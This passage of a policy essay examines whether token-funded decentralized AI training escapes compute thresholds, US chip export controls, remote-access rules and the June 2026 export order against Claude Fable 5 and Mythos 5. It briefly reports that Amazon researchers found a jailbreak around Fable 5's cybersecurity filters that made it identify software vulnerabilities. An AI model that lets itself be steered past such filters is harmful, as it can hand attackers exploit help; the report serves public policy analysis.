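| 10^25 FLOP | The EU's threshold | $24 million | $140 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | Upper limit for most Claude models of 2026 | $236 million | $1.4 billion |
| 3 × 10^26 FLOP | Nesov's supposition for the strongest | $710 million | $4.2 billion |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 in 2025 | $1.2 billion | $7 billion |

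A project could buy the same number of operations and still not get the same model. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes the low figures to rapid progress in algorithms. Anthropic spent billions of dollars on experiments to find those algorithms and keeps most of them secret. Someone who trained with 10^26 FLOP using published methods would get a weaker model. The disclosure therefore lowers the estimated hardware cost only for developers who know how to use the hardware as efficiently, and it suggests that others need more than money and chips.

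How long the methods stay secret then matters. backslashN worried that international agreements based on monitoring large computing clusters may fail, because smaller unmonitored clusters could soon be enough to train dangerous models. One such proposal would have developers publish their algorithms and would rely on controlling the hardware. Another commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier than the proposal's designers had assumed. Nesov answered that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require, which nobody outside the companies can yet say.

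Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports figures that Kaplan published for three versions of Claude Sonnet. The three versions were about equally good at predicting text after their initial training, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of general capability, and the gains came from reinforcement learning. A token network could therefore skip the initial training, start from a capable open model and concentrate on reinforcement learning, the stage that is easiest to spread across scattered hardware. It would then depend on a company or government continuing to release open models. Nobody has shown that a network of strangers can take such a model to the frontier.

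Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of California's, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). Drawing on the same figures, McCandlish argued that rules should also take account of what a model can do and how fast AI is speeding up research. A threshold of 10^25 would cover a run that 10,000 participants could complete for about $140 million, less than Bittensor's yearly emission. Bringing such a run within the law would be easier than finding the people responsible for it. Epoch AI argues that where enforcement relies on finding large data centers, regulators can't reach any model small enough for a decentralized network to train.

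That unreachable model gets larger as methods improve. If algorithms keep halving the compute needed for a given capability every nine months, then by early 2029 the cost of matching today's 10^26 FLOP model with 10,000 participants will fall from $1.4 billion to about $200 million, which is a year of Bittensor's emission. The leading developers will have moved well ahead by then, but a government worried about a particular capability, such as help with making a biological weapon, would gain only the two years until that date.

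## Chip export controls, smuggling and rented computing power

A developer can pay for a training run in tokens, but it still has to buy or rent chips. A few companies supply the most advanced ones, and the United States can regulate all of them to some degree. Export controls are therefore the rules a token-funded project would find hardest to avoid, though they target China and don't limit training as such.

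### Why chips are the narrowest chokepoint

Nvidia has no factory that can make its chips, so it depends on TSMC, which prints the circuits onto silicon with extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML builds machines that can do this, and the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China. Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and deliver data fast enough to keep it running. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all of this memory, and Kryś and colleagues note that it often accounts for nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips.

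Two of the three memory makers are South Korean, and TSMC and ASML are foreign too. Washington claims authority over them through its foreign direct product rules, which cover goods made abroad with American technology or equipment. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, used such rules to restrict more chipmaking machines and added new controls on high-bandwidth memory.

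BIS also had to deal with designers who might order AI chips from TSMC under another description. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets out checks for chip factories and packaging companies. A factory must presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is a data-center AI chip, which needs a license, unless it can show otherwise. In November 2026 BIS removed some of the ways to rebut that presumption for designers in restricted countries. McGuire (2026) writes in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that the government had not fully enforced the earlier rule, and that the change should keep Chinese shell companies from having AI chips made at TSMC and Samsung.

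Nobody has found a replacement for TSMC or ASML, although China has spent tens of billions of dollars trying. By contrast, a project that lost its bank or cloud provider could find another, as Covenant AI could have replaced Cloudflare. Training a model across many sites takes at least as many chips as training it in one place, so it doesn't reduce the dependence on TSMC and ASML. Kryś and colleagues suggest that governments could control a chip's usefulness for training more precisely by also restricting memory speed and the networking equipment inside servers.

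### What China may buy in December 2026

After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200, a Hopper-generation chip about as fast as an H100 but with more memory. BIS began reviewing applications individually in January 2026. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200s that trained Covenant-72B, stayed off limits. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), the H200s went to China through the United States so that the US government could collect a 25 percent tariff.

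BIS then approved the sale of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his powers under the export control statute to publish the license records in November 2026 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). If all the chips were as fast as an H100, they could have supplied more than twenty simultaneous 90-day training runs of 10^26 FLOP each.

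Far fewer chips had arrived by August, when ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). China was issuing its own import licenses case by case, and most of the chips the US allowed each company to buy had to stay outside the mainland, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). James also thinks the chips came too late for Nvidia, because Chinese-made ones had already taken over the domestic market.

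Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips, or a tenth of what BIS had approved. On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped these shipments, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). She gave no reason. Nvidia also left Chinese data-center sales out of its forecast (Betz, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, 2026).

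Two days later BIS put a new rule into effect, which changed the position for several other countries as well.

| Transaction | US rule in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Blackwell chips to China | Off limits |
| H200 chips to China | License, with individual review; Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| Advanced chips to a Chinese company's branch in another country | License |
| Advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | License since 19 November, unless the buyer or its parent has its headquarters in the United States |
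| Advanced chips for a data center, anywhere, that rents a lot of computing power to Chinese companies | License since 19 November |
| Advanced chips to most buyers in, for example, Germany or Japan | No license |

The last row matters most for a token project. A Swiss foundation that raised money in a token sale could buy Nvidia's best chips for a data center in Germany without approval from any American official. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licenses worldwide and put some models' weights under export control. BIS never enforced it, and the November 2026 rule formally removed it, including the controls on weights. However, the June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 applied export control to particular models.

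McGuire thinks Congress will probably tighten export controls by the end of the year through three measures, including the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act. The AI Overwatch Act would keep Blackwell chips out of China for at least eighteen months, regardless of what the president wants. The MATCH Act would ban exports to China of all ASML's deep ultraviolet immersion machines, an older type that can still make fairly advanced chips.

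### How many chips leak

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells chip industry data, has published one of the few estimates. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary, reports that the firm's data shows more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips in China. An H100 with its share of servers and cooling draws about 1.4 kilowatts, so 1.5 gigawatts would power roughly a million of them. Newer chips draw more power each but do more work per watt. A million H100s would be 6 or 7 percent of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025, and more than the 879,000 that BIS approved for China in one half-year.

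The estimate comes from a single firm and could be far off, and official evidence accounts for only a small part of it. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving exports and attempted exports of at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. At $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, or 0.5% of the estimated million. Either prosecutors have found very little of the trade or the estimate is much too high.

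On 3 December 2026, senators tried to get a better estimate of the number of diverted chips from Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. Two days earlier, House members had questioned him privately for more than eleven hours. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that computers containing Nvidia's chips "are being smuggled", but maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. McGuire considers the number of diverted chips the most important thing the hearings could have established, and writes that Huang could not or would not provide it.

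Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. McGuire, citing the New York Times, writes that ownership of Megaspeed passed to a new Singaporean entity in November 2023, three weeks after the United States blocked sales of AI chips to companies headquartered in China. Megaspeed ended that year with $5.7 million in cash, then won Alibaba as its main customer, received billions of dollars in financing and bought billions of dollars' worth of chips. Suppliers didn't need a license because the buyer was Singaporean on paper. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it.

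In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips and that Nvidia would keep investigating. McGuire calls the affair at least a massive compliance failure and sees it as a warning about leaving enforcement to private companies.

If the allegations are right, Megaspeed used its legal home much as shipowners use foreign flags to avoid stricter rules. The law depended on where the buyer had its headquarters, which a company can change within weeks. The new license requirement for Singapore depends mainly on where the chips are going, which is harder to change. The rule also includes a warning that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status in the American export control system, much as careless ship registries lose their place on the Paris MoU's white list.

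The financing was conventional, because a buyer who could borrow billions of dollars and count on a large customer had no need for tokens.

### Renting a chip instead of buying it

Officials can require a license to ship a chip across a border. If a company in Shanghai instead rents the same chip in Malaysia, the chip stays there, and the company sends data and programs over the internet and receives a trained model in return. Until November 2026, American law required a license to sell the chip to the Shanghai company or its Malaysian branch, but Chinese companies could lawfully rent large numbers of chips from a Malaysian owner.

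The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the new rule's aim as treating remote access more like physical shipments. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) The text of the rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a license to ship or transfer advanced chips when the supplier has "knowledge" that they are going to a data center that will provide significant computing power to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or have a parent company headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The license requirement applies to the chips themselves, so the rule is narrower than in news reports that have described it as treating remote access as an export.

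A data center that takes on such a customer after receiving its chips also needs a license. Centers that were already serving such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a license, or they risk losing access to American chips. BIS reviews each application individually.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains how BIS measures "significant". It adds up the total processing performance (TPP) of the chips serving such customers and sets the limit at 12 million. A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

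989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

At 35 percent of their peak speed, 760 H100s could perform about 2 × 10^24 FLOP in ninety days. That is four times the compute used to train Covenant-72B, a fifth of the EU's threshold and a fiftieth of California's. The limit is therefore stricter than either threshold, but it measures the capacity a data center rents out. It also applies only to customers from certain countries, so a German company could rent 76,000 H100s without triggering it.

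BIS anticipated that a customer might spread its work over several sites, so the limit covers "linked data centers", meaning networked facilities that share resources and balance work as a single whole. The agency exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or products, because it considers them less risky. Applying that exemption requires knowing what the chips are computing, because the same chips could also train a language model.

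The rule appears to have affected business even before the February deadline. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or providers have delayed or canceled since the rule. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to move training to data centers inside China and run finished models abroad.

The rule may face legal challenges. Morrison Foerster considers some of the agency's statements about the legality of earlier rentals contestable. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027. A statute would give the controls a stronger legal basis. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would extend the export control law itself to remote use of controlled technology.

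### Customer checks and location checks

A limit on renting to Chinese companies works only if the owner of the chips knows who is renting them. The rule requires data centers, chip factories and exporters to investigate their customers, including who indirectly owns them. It does not create a general duty for cloud companies to identify everyone who rents a chip, a duty Commerce proposed for American providers in January 2024. Kryś and colleagues judged in 2025 that work on customer identification was moving too slowly to counter developers who split training runs among providers.

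Location checks deal with smuggling instead. A server at a known place sends a chip a message and times the answer. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that answers after 10 milliseconds can be no more than

200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 kilometers away.

Network delays make a chip seem farther away than it is, so the check gives a maximum distance but not an exact position. With several servers, it can confirm that a chip is in roughly the right region. In December 2025, Nvidia presented monitoring software as optional for customers. Huang told the Senate that the company had deployed a tool called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling, and that no company could stop smuggling alone. An optional check is least likely to cover smuggled chips, because smugglers have no reason to install it.

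A location check also can't identify the user. A chip permitted to be in Malaysia would pass the check even while a customer in another country used it to train a model. To control both smuggling and rentals, a government would need location checks for chips and identity checks for renters, and decentralized compute markets make identity checks difficult.

### Markets that rent out chips for tokens

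Akash, Render, io.net and Aethir are the best-known decentralized compute markets, and each has its own token.

| | Matching | Checking | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akash | The renter posts a job, owners bid, and the renter picks one | Auditors can vouch for an owner's description of the equipment | The renter's deposit pays the owner bit by bit while the lease runs |
| Render | The network assigns jobs to owners, partly by how many tokens they have locked up | The network confirms a finished job before paying | Customers' payments destroy tokens, and the network creates new ones for owners |
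| io.net | The renter chooses chips from a pool and can combine them into a cluster | The network tests the machines at intervals | Tokens or stablecoins |
| Aethir | The network directs customers to professional hosts with data-center chips | Independent "checkers" test the hosts' machines | Tokens, with extra rewards for hosts and checkers |

Render began as a way for artists to rent graphics chips. *AI-Based Crypto Tokens* (Mafrur, 2025) describes how it pays chip owners only after they complete a verified rendering job, which is recorded on the blockchain. This method suits rendering because a customer can see whether a picture came out right, but a contribution to a training run is much harder to check. The tests on io.net and Aethir confirm that a machine exists and performs as advertised, which is a weaker assurance than Covenant AI got by testing the training updates themselves.

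Identity checks vary by seller. On Akash, a renter needs little more than a crypto wallet. A professional host that leases hundreds of chips to a business is much more likely to want a contract with a named customer, because it answers to its lenders and Nvidia.

Mafrur reviewed ten AI token projects and found that only one, Cortex, ran its AI computation on a blockchain. The others, including Render and Bittensor, run it on ordinary computers and use the blockchain for payments, records and voting. He concludes that many of these projects copy the structure of centralized AI services and add a token, without offering much new. His criticism is fair as a judgment of the technology, since a renter who only wants cheap chips gets the same H100 from either kind of service.

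The payment system matters most to regulators, because an owner who takes payment from an anonymous wallet may not know which country the renter is in. Decentralized markets leave the chips under national jurisdiction but remove some of the records needed to enforce customer rules.

### How much these markets have to offer

The largest figures for these networks come from their own advertising. Wu found that io.net listed 327,000 registered computing devices, but only about 2,000 to 7,000 were active on a typical day, depending on the measure. The 327,000 included every device that had ever signed up, along with fake devices that flooded the network in 2024. Aethir has advertised more than 400,000 units of computing capacity, and Wu warns that no independent body checks such figures.

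The devices also differ widely, from gaming cards in people's homes to H100s in data centers. A generous assumption would be that io.net's active devices were all H100s and that one developer could rent them all.

| | H100s | Time to perform 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| io.net, low count | 2,000 | 4.5 years |
| io.net, high count | 7,000 | 16 months |
| A run in one data center | 37,000 | 90 days |

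The real times would be longer because of the losses from scattered training, and a frontier developer would have moved on to a better model by then. The largest single data center at the end of 2025 held up to 300,000 H100-equivalents, more than forty times io.net's high count.

Revenue is a better measure of actual use than device counts. Akash earned about $1 million from leases in the first quarter of 2025, and its dollar revenue fell in the following quarters, partly because its token lost value. At $2.95 an hour per H100, $1 million is enough to rent about 157 H100s for a quarter. Bittensor's whole network took in $43 million in the first quarter of 2026, enough to rent about 6,700 at that rate. Anthropic's latest quarterly bill for compute and infrastructure was almost $10 billion, more than 200 times Bittensor's revenue.

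Most of these networks also sell computing power for less than it costs them. Wu reports that Chutes, Bittensor's leading subnet, paid out 20 to 40 times more in token rewards than it earned from customers. Render created more tokens for owners than its customers' payments destroyed, though the gap narrowed in 2025. People who buy the tokens cover the difference, so investors are subsidizing the developers who rent on these networks. Wu points out that Amazon, Microsoft and Google also subsidized their cloud businesses early on. But their subsidies did not depend on a token's daily price.

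### Whether the new rule reaches token markets

A typical owner on one of these markets has far fewer than 760 H100s, so the November rule would not apply to that owner alone. Covenant-72B gives an idea of the scale. Twenty participants with eight B200s each had 160 chips, and a B200 has a TPP of about 36,000:

160 × 36,000 ≈ 5.8 million

The whole run was under half the limit, even counted as one data center. A run near the frontier would be far above the limit if its thousands of separately owned servers counted as "linked". They seem to fit the definition, since they share work and hold copies of the same model. But BIS apparently wrote the definition for companies that operate several sites, and no court has interpreted it.

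The rule also depends on what the supplier knows. Under American export law, being aware of a high probability that something is true counts as knowing it, and deliberately ignoring the facts can be evidence of that awareness. An owner who rents a thousand H100s to anonymous wallets might therefore struggle to claim ignorance, while a hobbyist renting out two gaming cards would face little legal risk.

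The hardest problem is identifying a customer's nationality when the customer is a network. BIS looks at a company's headquarters and ultimate parent. A Cayman Islands foundation has its headquarters there, and its token holders in many countries are not a parent company in any ordinary sense. If such a foundation rented chips in Japan, the rule would probably not apply unless someone showed that a Chinese company controlled the foundation, even if people in China held many of its tokens.

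Export controls therefore leave a token-funded developer outside China mostly free, provided it buys or rents openly and has no Chinese owner. It would lose little by complying. The controls matter more to contributors inside China, who can't lawfully obtain chips such as the B200. Covenant AI's software would not have kept them out, but an American company that knowingly paid for their work would take a considerable legal risk.

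### Chinese developers and the ordinary route

Chinese companies have had the strongest reasons to get around American chip controls, and they have relied on conventional financing. DeepSeek grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, which paid for its chips. Moonshot, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, raised money from investors including Alibaba and Tencent. DeepSeek and Moonshot have both published the weights of their leading models.

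DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips that Nvidia designed to comply with the American limits of the time. The final run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, which DeepSeek priced at $5.6 million. The model uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token of text, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

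That is about seven times the compute of Covenant-72B. Moonshot's Kimi K2, from July 2025, comes to about 3 × 10^24 FLOP by the same method. Neither figure includes earlier experiments. DeepSeek used about as many chips as io.net's low count of active devices, but its chips were identical and in one place, with fast connections and a staff that knew how to use them.

The H800 was legal to export when DeepSeek's chips were made, but the United States restricted it in October 2023. Chinese developers have since used licensed H200s, Chinese chips, computing power rented abroad, which was lawful until November 2026, and, if SemiAnalysis is right, many smuggled chips. The controls have made computing power scarcer and more expensive for them without cutting it off.

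In December 2026 the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies, including Moonshot, and trail the strongest American models by some months. Covenant-72B, finished in March 2026, performed about as well as Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023. By that rough measure, an unrestricted, token-funded network of strangers was more than two and a half years behind the frontier, while well-funded companies working under export controls were less than a year behind. Some of the difference comes from skill and some from the amount of compute, and the gap would be smaller if Covenant AI had used a newer design.

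The November rule could send some Chinese demand to token markets, since large conventional cloud providers now need a license to serve it. But these markets could absorb very little of that demand, because the $12.58 billion of delayed or canceled cloud business is more than 3,000 times Akash's annualized revenue in early 2025. A market that attracted these customers would also soon have hosts large enough for BIS to regulate.

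## The June 2026 US order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department extended export controls from chips to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off worldwide that evening. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, calls the order the first known use of export controls on a specific frontier model. Supporters of decentralized AI took the episode as proof that a government can turn off any model a company runs.

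### Eighteen days under export control

On 9 June, Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. It released Fable 5 to the public with filters that block many cybersecurity requests, and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. in Washington, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person anywhere access to either model and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Reuters' *Anthropic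 disables most advanced AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) adds that Anthropic asked Amazon's cloud business to do the same for all users in all regions. Willison (2026), a programmer, was sending Fable 5 a message about once a minute and lost access at 9:59 p.m., less than five hours after the letter arrived.

Lutnick gave no reason in his letter. Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's filters, and used it to make the model identify software vulnerabilities. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) summarizes the government's side as described by David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. Sacks said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model.

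Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* disputes how serious the flaw was. The technique amounted to asking the model to read code and fix its faults, and it turned up minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports later tests in which weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic was judging its own product, but the government published no contrary evidence with its order.

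On 26 June Lutnick let selected American organizations use Mythos 5, and on 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but rejects harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models before release. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

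For eighteen days, the United States had a licensing rule for one company's models that covered access but not training. Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to voluntarily let the government vet their models before release. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, argued that the letter imposed the mandatory approval the order had disclaimed, with even less process. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to. According to S&P Global (2026), he added that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary route.

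### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice notifying one company that it needs a license for a particular export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public notice or comment. Commerce has often used such letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls this letter's breadth unprecedented.

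The legal powers cited in the letter fit the order poorly. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick cited a rule on military-intelligence uses by people from listed countries such as Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied it to foreigners of every nationality. He did not identify any military-intelligence use. He also cited a power to put interim controls on emerging technologies. Members of Congress (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans, asked him whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the statute requires for using that power.

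A more basic doubt is whether Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner uses its model. Rozenshtein separates three things that the government might be trying to control:

- The weights are the clearest case, because they are the technology itself. Anthropic's users never receive them, so a control on weights would mainly affect foreign employees who work with them.
- The model's answers might count if they contain information needed to develop or use a controlled item, such as equipment for cyberattacks.
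- Access to the running model is the hardest to fit under export law, and it is what Anthropic understood the order to cover.

Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country only if the technology is "released". BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The Harvard essay draws a comparison with ordinary software, where a company may give a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable version of a program even though an expert could laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

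The government's best reply is that users can copy a model's abilities by training another model on a huge number of its answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. But if the possibility of reconstructing source code doesn't make a program an export, the possibility of distillation probably doesn't make access to a model an export.

The House and BIS have both acted as if the law were unclear. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act, and BIS wrote its November rule to cover chips instead of rentals. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the Anthropic order on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which reduced the need for a court to decide the question.

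### Weights that anyone can download

American export rules exempt software and technology already freely available to the public. The Harvard essay raises this exemption as a possible defense for Anthropic, but Anthropic had opened access to Fable 5 without publishing its weights. The exemption fits a model like Covenant-72B, which anyone can download, much better.

Reddie (2026) notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that even the Biden administration's short-lived control on weights did not cover open-weight models, because nobody can contain a model once people around the world have copies. Sanctions law would be hard to use instead. The 1977 emergency powers act, which the Treasury used against Tornado Cash, bars the president from controlling "informational materials", and a developer could argue that published weights qualify.

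Under these rules, a developer that keeps its model on its own servers can get a letter like Lutnick's, while one that gives the model away is largely exempt. Commerce wrote the exemption and could narrow it, but a new rule would not recall copies that people already have.

It is less clear whether the government could forbid the publication of weights in advance. In 1999 a panel of a federal appeals court ruled for Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish encryption code without an export license, because the licensing system restrained speech. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules. A developer might make the same argument about weights, but it would be weaker, because programmers read source code to exchange ideas and nobody reads billions of parameters that way.

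### The rise in token prices

Advocates of decentralized AI responded within a day. Jake Brukhman, founder of the crypto investment firm CoinFund, called AI models a major target for government control. Stephanie's *CoinFund founder says Anthropic order proves AI control risk* quotes his claim that "there is enough commodity GPU compute in the world to compete on the frontier". Zach Pandl, head of research at Grayscale, argued that a few companies in the United States and China control the best models, so a single directive or lawsuit can cut off access worldwide. He presented Bittensor as an alternative.

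Both Brukhman and Grayscale had money at stake. *Our Investment in Pluralis* (Brukhman, Braathen and Sharma) announces that CoinFund financed Pluralis Research, one of the decentralized-training startups Brukhman recommended. *Is Decentralized AI About to Have a Moment?* (Jones, 2026) reports that Grayscale had applied to turn its Bittensor trust into an exchange-traded fund and had raised Bittensor to about 43 percent of its AI fund. Their financial interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but Brukhman counted existing chips rather than only those whose owners would join a network.

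Traders at first accepted the argument for decentralized AI. Bittensor's TAO rose as much as 30 percent within twelve hours of the shutdown and peaked near $283, according to The Defiant's *Fable's Shutdown Hands Crypto Its Case for Decentralized AI*. By 18 June it had fallen back to about $236. Akash's token gained 18 percent over the week, while bitcoin fell slightly.

The gain did not last. TAO closed at $201 on 10 June, two days before the order, according to AMBCrypto. By late July it cost about $190. It returned to $265 on 7 September, but *Top Reasons Why Bittensor (TAO) Price is Surging Today* (Bevah, 2026) attributes that rise to new ways to trade the token, network upgrades and other causes. In early December it was around $153, about a quarter less than before the order.

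The rise in TAO's price did little to finance training, even at its peak. Bittensor issued 3,600 new TAO a day, so an extra $82 per token added about $300,000 a day to what it could pay all its contributors. A year at that price would have added more than $100 million, but the price fell within days, too soon for anyone to plan a large training run around it.

Some investors in the field doubted that the shutdown changed much. Jesus Rodriguez, who founded the crypto data firm Sentora, told The Defiant that the gap between decentralized models and those of the leading companies had widened. Haseeb Qureshi of the venture firm Dragonfly expected crypto to help people use existing open models privately and cheaply, rather than train new ones.

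### Who would receive the letter

Lutnick's order worked because one company held the only copies of the model and ran every server that used it, directly or through its cloud partners. To stop a training run like Covenant-72B's, Commerce could have written to the team that ran the validator, the company that stored the updates, or participants in the United States. But a participant abroad who dealt with no American company could have ignored the letter.

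Until its weights are published, though, a permissionless run may be more exposed to export law than Anthropic's service was. If participants in several countries shared copies of a controlled model, as Covenant-72B's contributors shared theirs, they would be sending the weights abroad, which Rozenshtein considers the case most clearly covered by export law. The team could perhaps avoid this exposure by publishing every version during training and claiming the exemption for published technology.

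An order to stop would also have less effect the later it came. Near the end of such a run, every participant has a copy of the almost finished model, and any of them could put it online. Even if Commerce ended the training, it would still have to persuade dozens of participants to delete their copies.

| Who receives the order | Before the weights are public | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
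| The team running the training | Can stop the run | Can withhold later versions |
| American participants | Must stop contributing | Can delete only their own copies |
| Storage and download sites | Can interrupt the exchange of updates | Can remove their copy |
| Cloud companies | Can stop renting chips for the run | Can refuse to run the model for customers |
| Copy holders abroad | Mostly beyond the order | Mostly beyond the order |

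Pluralis plans to split a model's weights among participants so that nobody ever holds all of them. The network could then charge for using the model and pay the people who trained it, which is hard to do with an open model. But a government could shut this model down more easily than an open one, so token projects face a tradeoff between earning revenue and resisting shutdown. If enough participants, or the companies hosting their machines, obeyed an order to disconnect, the model would stop working unless the network kept spare copies of the missing parts elsewhere.

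Once weights are public, an order can still reduce the number of people who use them. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter, more than the memory of twelve H100s, so most people would need a company to run it for them. Large cloud companies would probably obey the order, and use would fall, as it did when the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash. A foreign intelligence service or a well-funded criminal group could rent or buy the hardware and run the model anyway, so the order would mostly affect ordinary users, who were not the reason the government issued it.

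A model can fall outside such an order without token financing. If Anthropic's tests are right, Lutnick's letter denied Fable 5's users a vulnerability-finding ability that Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 offered to anyone. The four members of Congress asked Lutnick whether open-weight models with similar capabilities remained unrestricted.

### Arbitrary orders and dangerous models

The events of June make a strong case for escaping such orders. Lutnick gave no reason, published no criteria, and singled out a company that was already fighting the government in court. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had responded by labeling it a supply-chain risk. Rozenshtein reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order. Businesses outside the United States lost a tool in one evening because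 of a dispute they had no say in. Illia Polosukhin, a co-founder of the blockchain project NEAR, said the government had shown that it could ban any American internet product on a whim.

Those who want a way to stop models point to what Mythos 5 can do. Anthropic says it finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people. Qureshi, a crypto investor, called cheap and unrestricted access to such a model "basically a bazooka" and said he did not want North Korea to have it. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out the argument for acting before the facts are certain. On this argument, officials can stop access first and judge the technical evidence later, because a mistaken suspension interrupts customers' service for a few weeks, while dangerous weights cannot be taken back once the developer publishes them.

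Because Anthropic kept control of Fable 5, it could also repair the model by adding a filter while it was offline. Every user got the new version when Fable 5 returned. Someone running their own copy of an open model can leave such a filter out.

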